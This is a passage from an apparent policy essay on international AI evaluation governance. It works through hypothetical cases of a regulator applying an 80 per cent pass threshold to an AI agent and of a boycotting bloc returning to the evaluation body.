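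A bank regulator in a country outside both blocs now has to decide whether banks may use the agent. Its rules require a pass rate of at least 80 per cent. The agent meets that threshold in the body's results but not in those of the bloc's laboratory, although the two scores are statistically indistinguishable. Together the laboratories recorded 805 passes in 1,000 tasks, or 80.5 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so the true rate could easily be below 80 per cent.

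The regulator should decide in advance how sure it wants to be. It could require the whole margin of error to lie above 80 per cent, in which case the agent would fail for now. The company could ask for a longer test, but reducing the margin to one point would take about 6,000 tasks. The regulator should also check the score in the language of the company's customers before arguing about the average.

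The regulator makes this decision under its own law, so the bloc cannot undo it by denouncing the body. The body does not make the decision itself, just as the aviation agency does not close airports to foreign airlines. Private buyers may not need a regulator. An insurer could charge a bank more for using an agent without a published result, which would give the company a commercial reason to want one.

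This step could fail in several ways. The company may release an update the following week that the scores don't cover. The bloc may threaten the country's exports, and a small country may give in. Trager and colleagues note that when one state cuts a country off over safety, other governments may follow, which would spread the cost of resisting such threats. But governments could also follow one another in giving in. A regulator with few technical staff may treat a score of 82 per cent as a certificate of safety, although the agent failed nearly one task in five.

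### The way back

Two years later, the bloc's companies are losing foreign contracts, and its governments would like to influence the next set of tests without admitting that the boycott was a mistake.

The published proposals include little about how a state could return. Belfield would let members reassess an excluded state once it complied, which suits a state that was shut out better than one that left in protest. Scher and colleagues would invite all parties to a review conference every three years, but a state that had withdrawn would no longer be a party. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* suggests discouraging arbitrary withdrawals by rating countries on how fully they participate and linking the ratings to their international reputation. A government that left over alleged bias would probably cite a poor rating as more proof of it.

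A gentler method could follow the example of 1983, when an assurance about Israel ended the American boycott of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the invented case, the body could confirm that the bloc's seat was still open and that its laboratories had the same rights as any others. The bloc could then return without endorsing the old report or making the body withdraw it.

The bloc could also return in stages. Its laboratory would first take a new proficiency test and begin submitting tasks. Its government would then take up its seat and start paying its share of the budget, without being charged for the years it was away. Any member could ask for a disputed model to be tested again by laboratories that had not taken part the first time. A retest would give the bloc something to show its public, and the body would learn whether its first result held up.

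Some members would object that the bloc had avoided two years of payments and still got a say in the tests. If returning were too easy, other governments might threaten to leave whenever they disliked a score. The body could discourage this by offering returning states only the concessions open to every member, though it would then have less to offer a powerful state. If the bloc demanded that its rival be removed from the board, the body would have to refuse, because accepting would probably start another boycott. It could still keep the bloc's laboratory involved and leave the bloc's seat empty.
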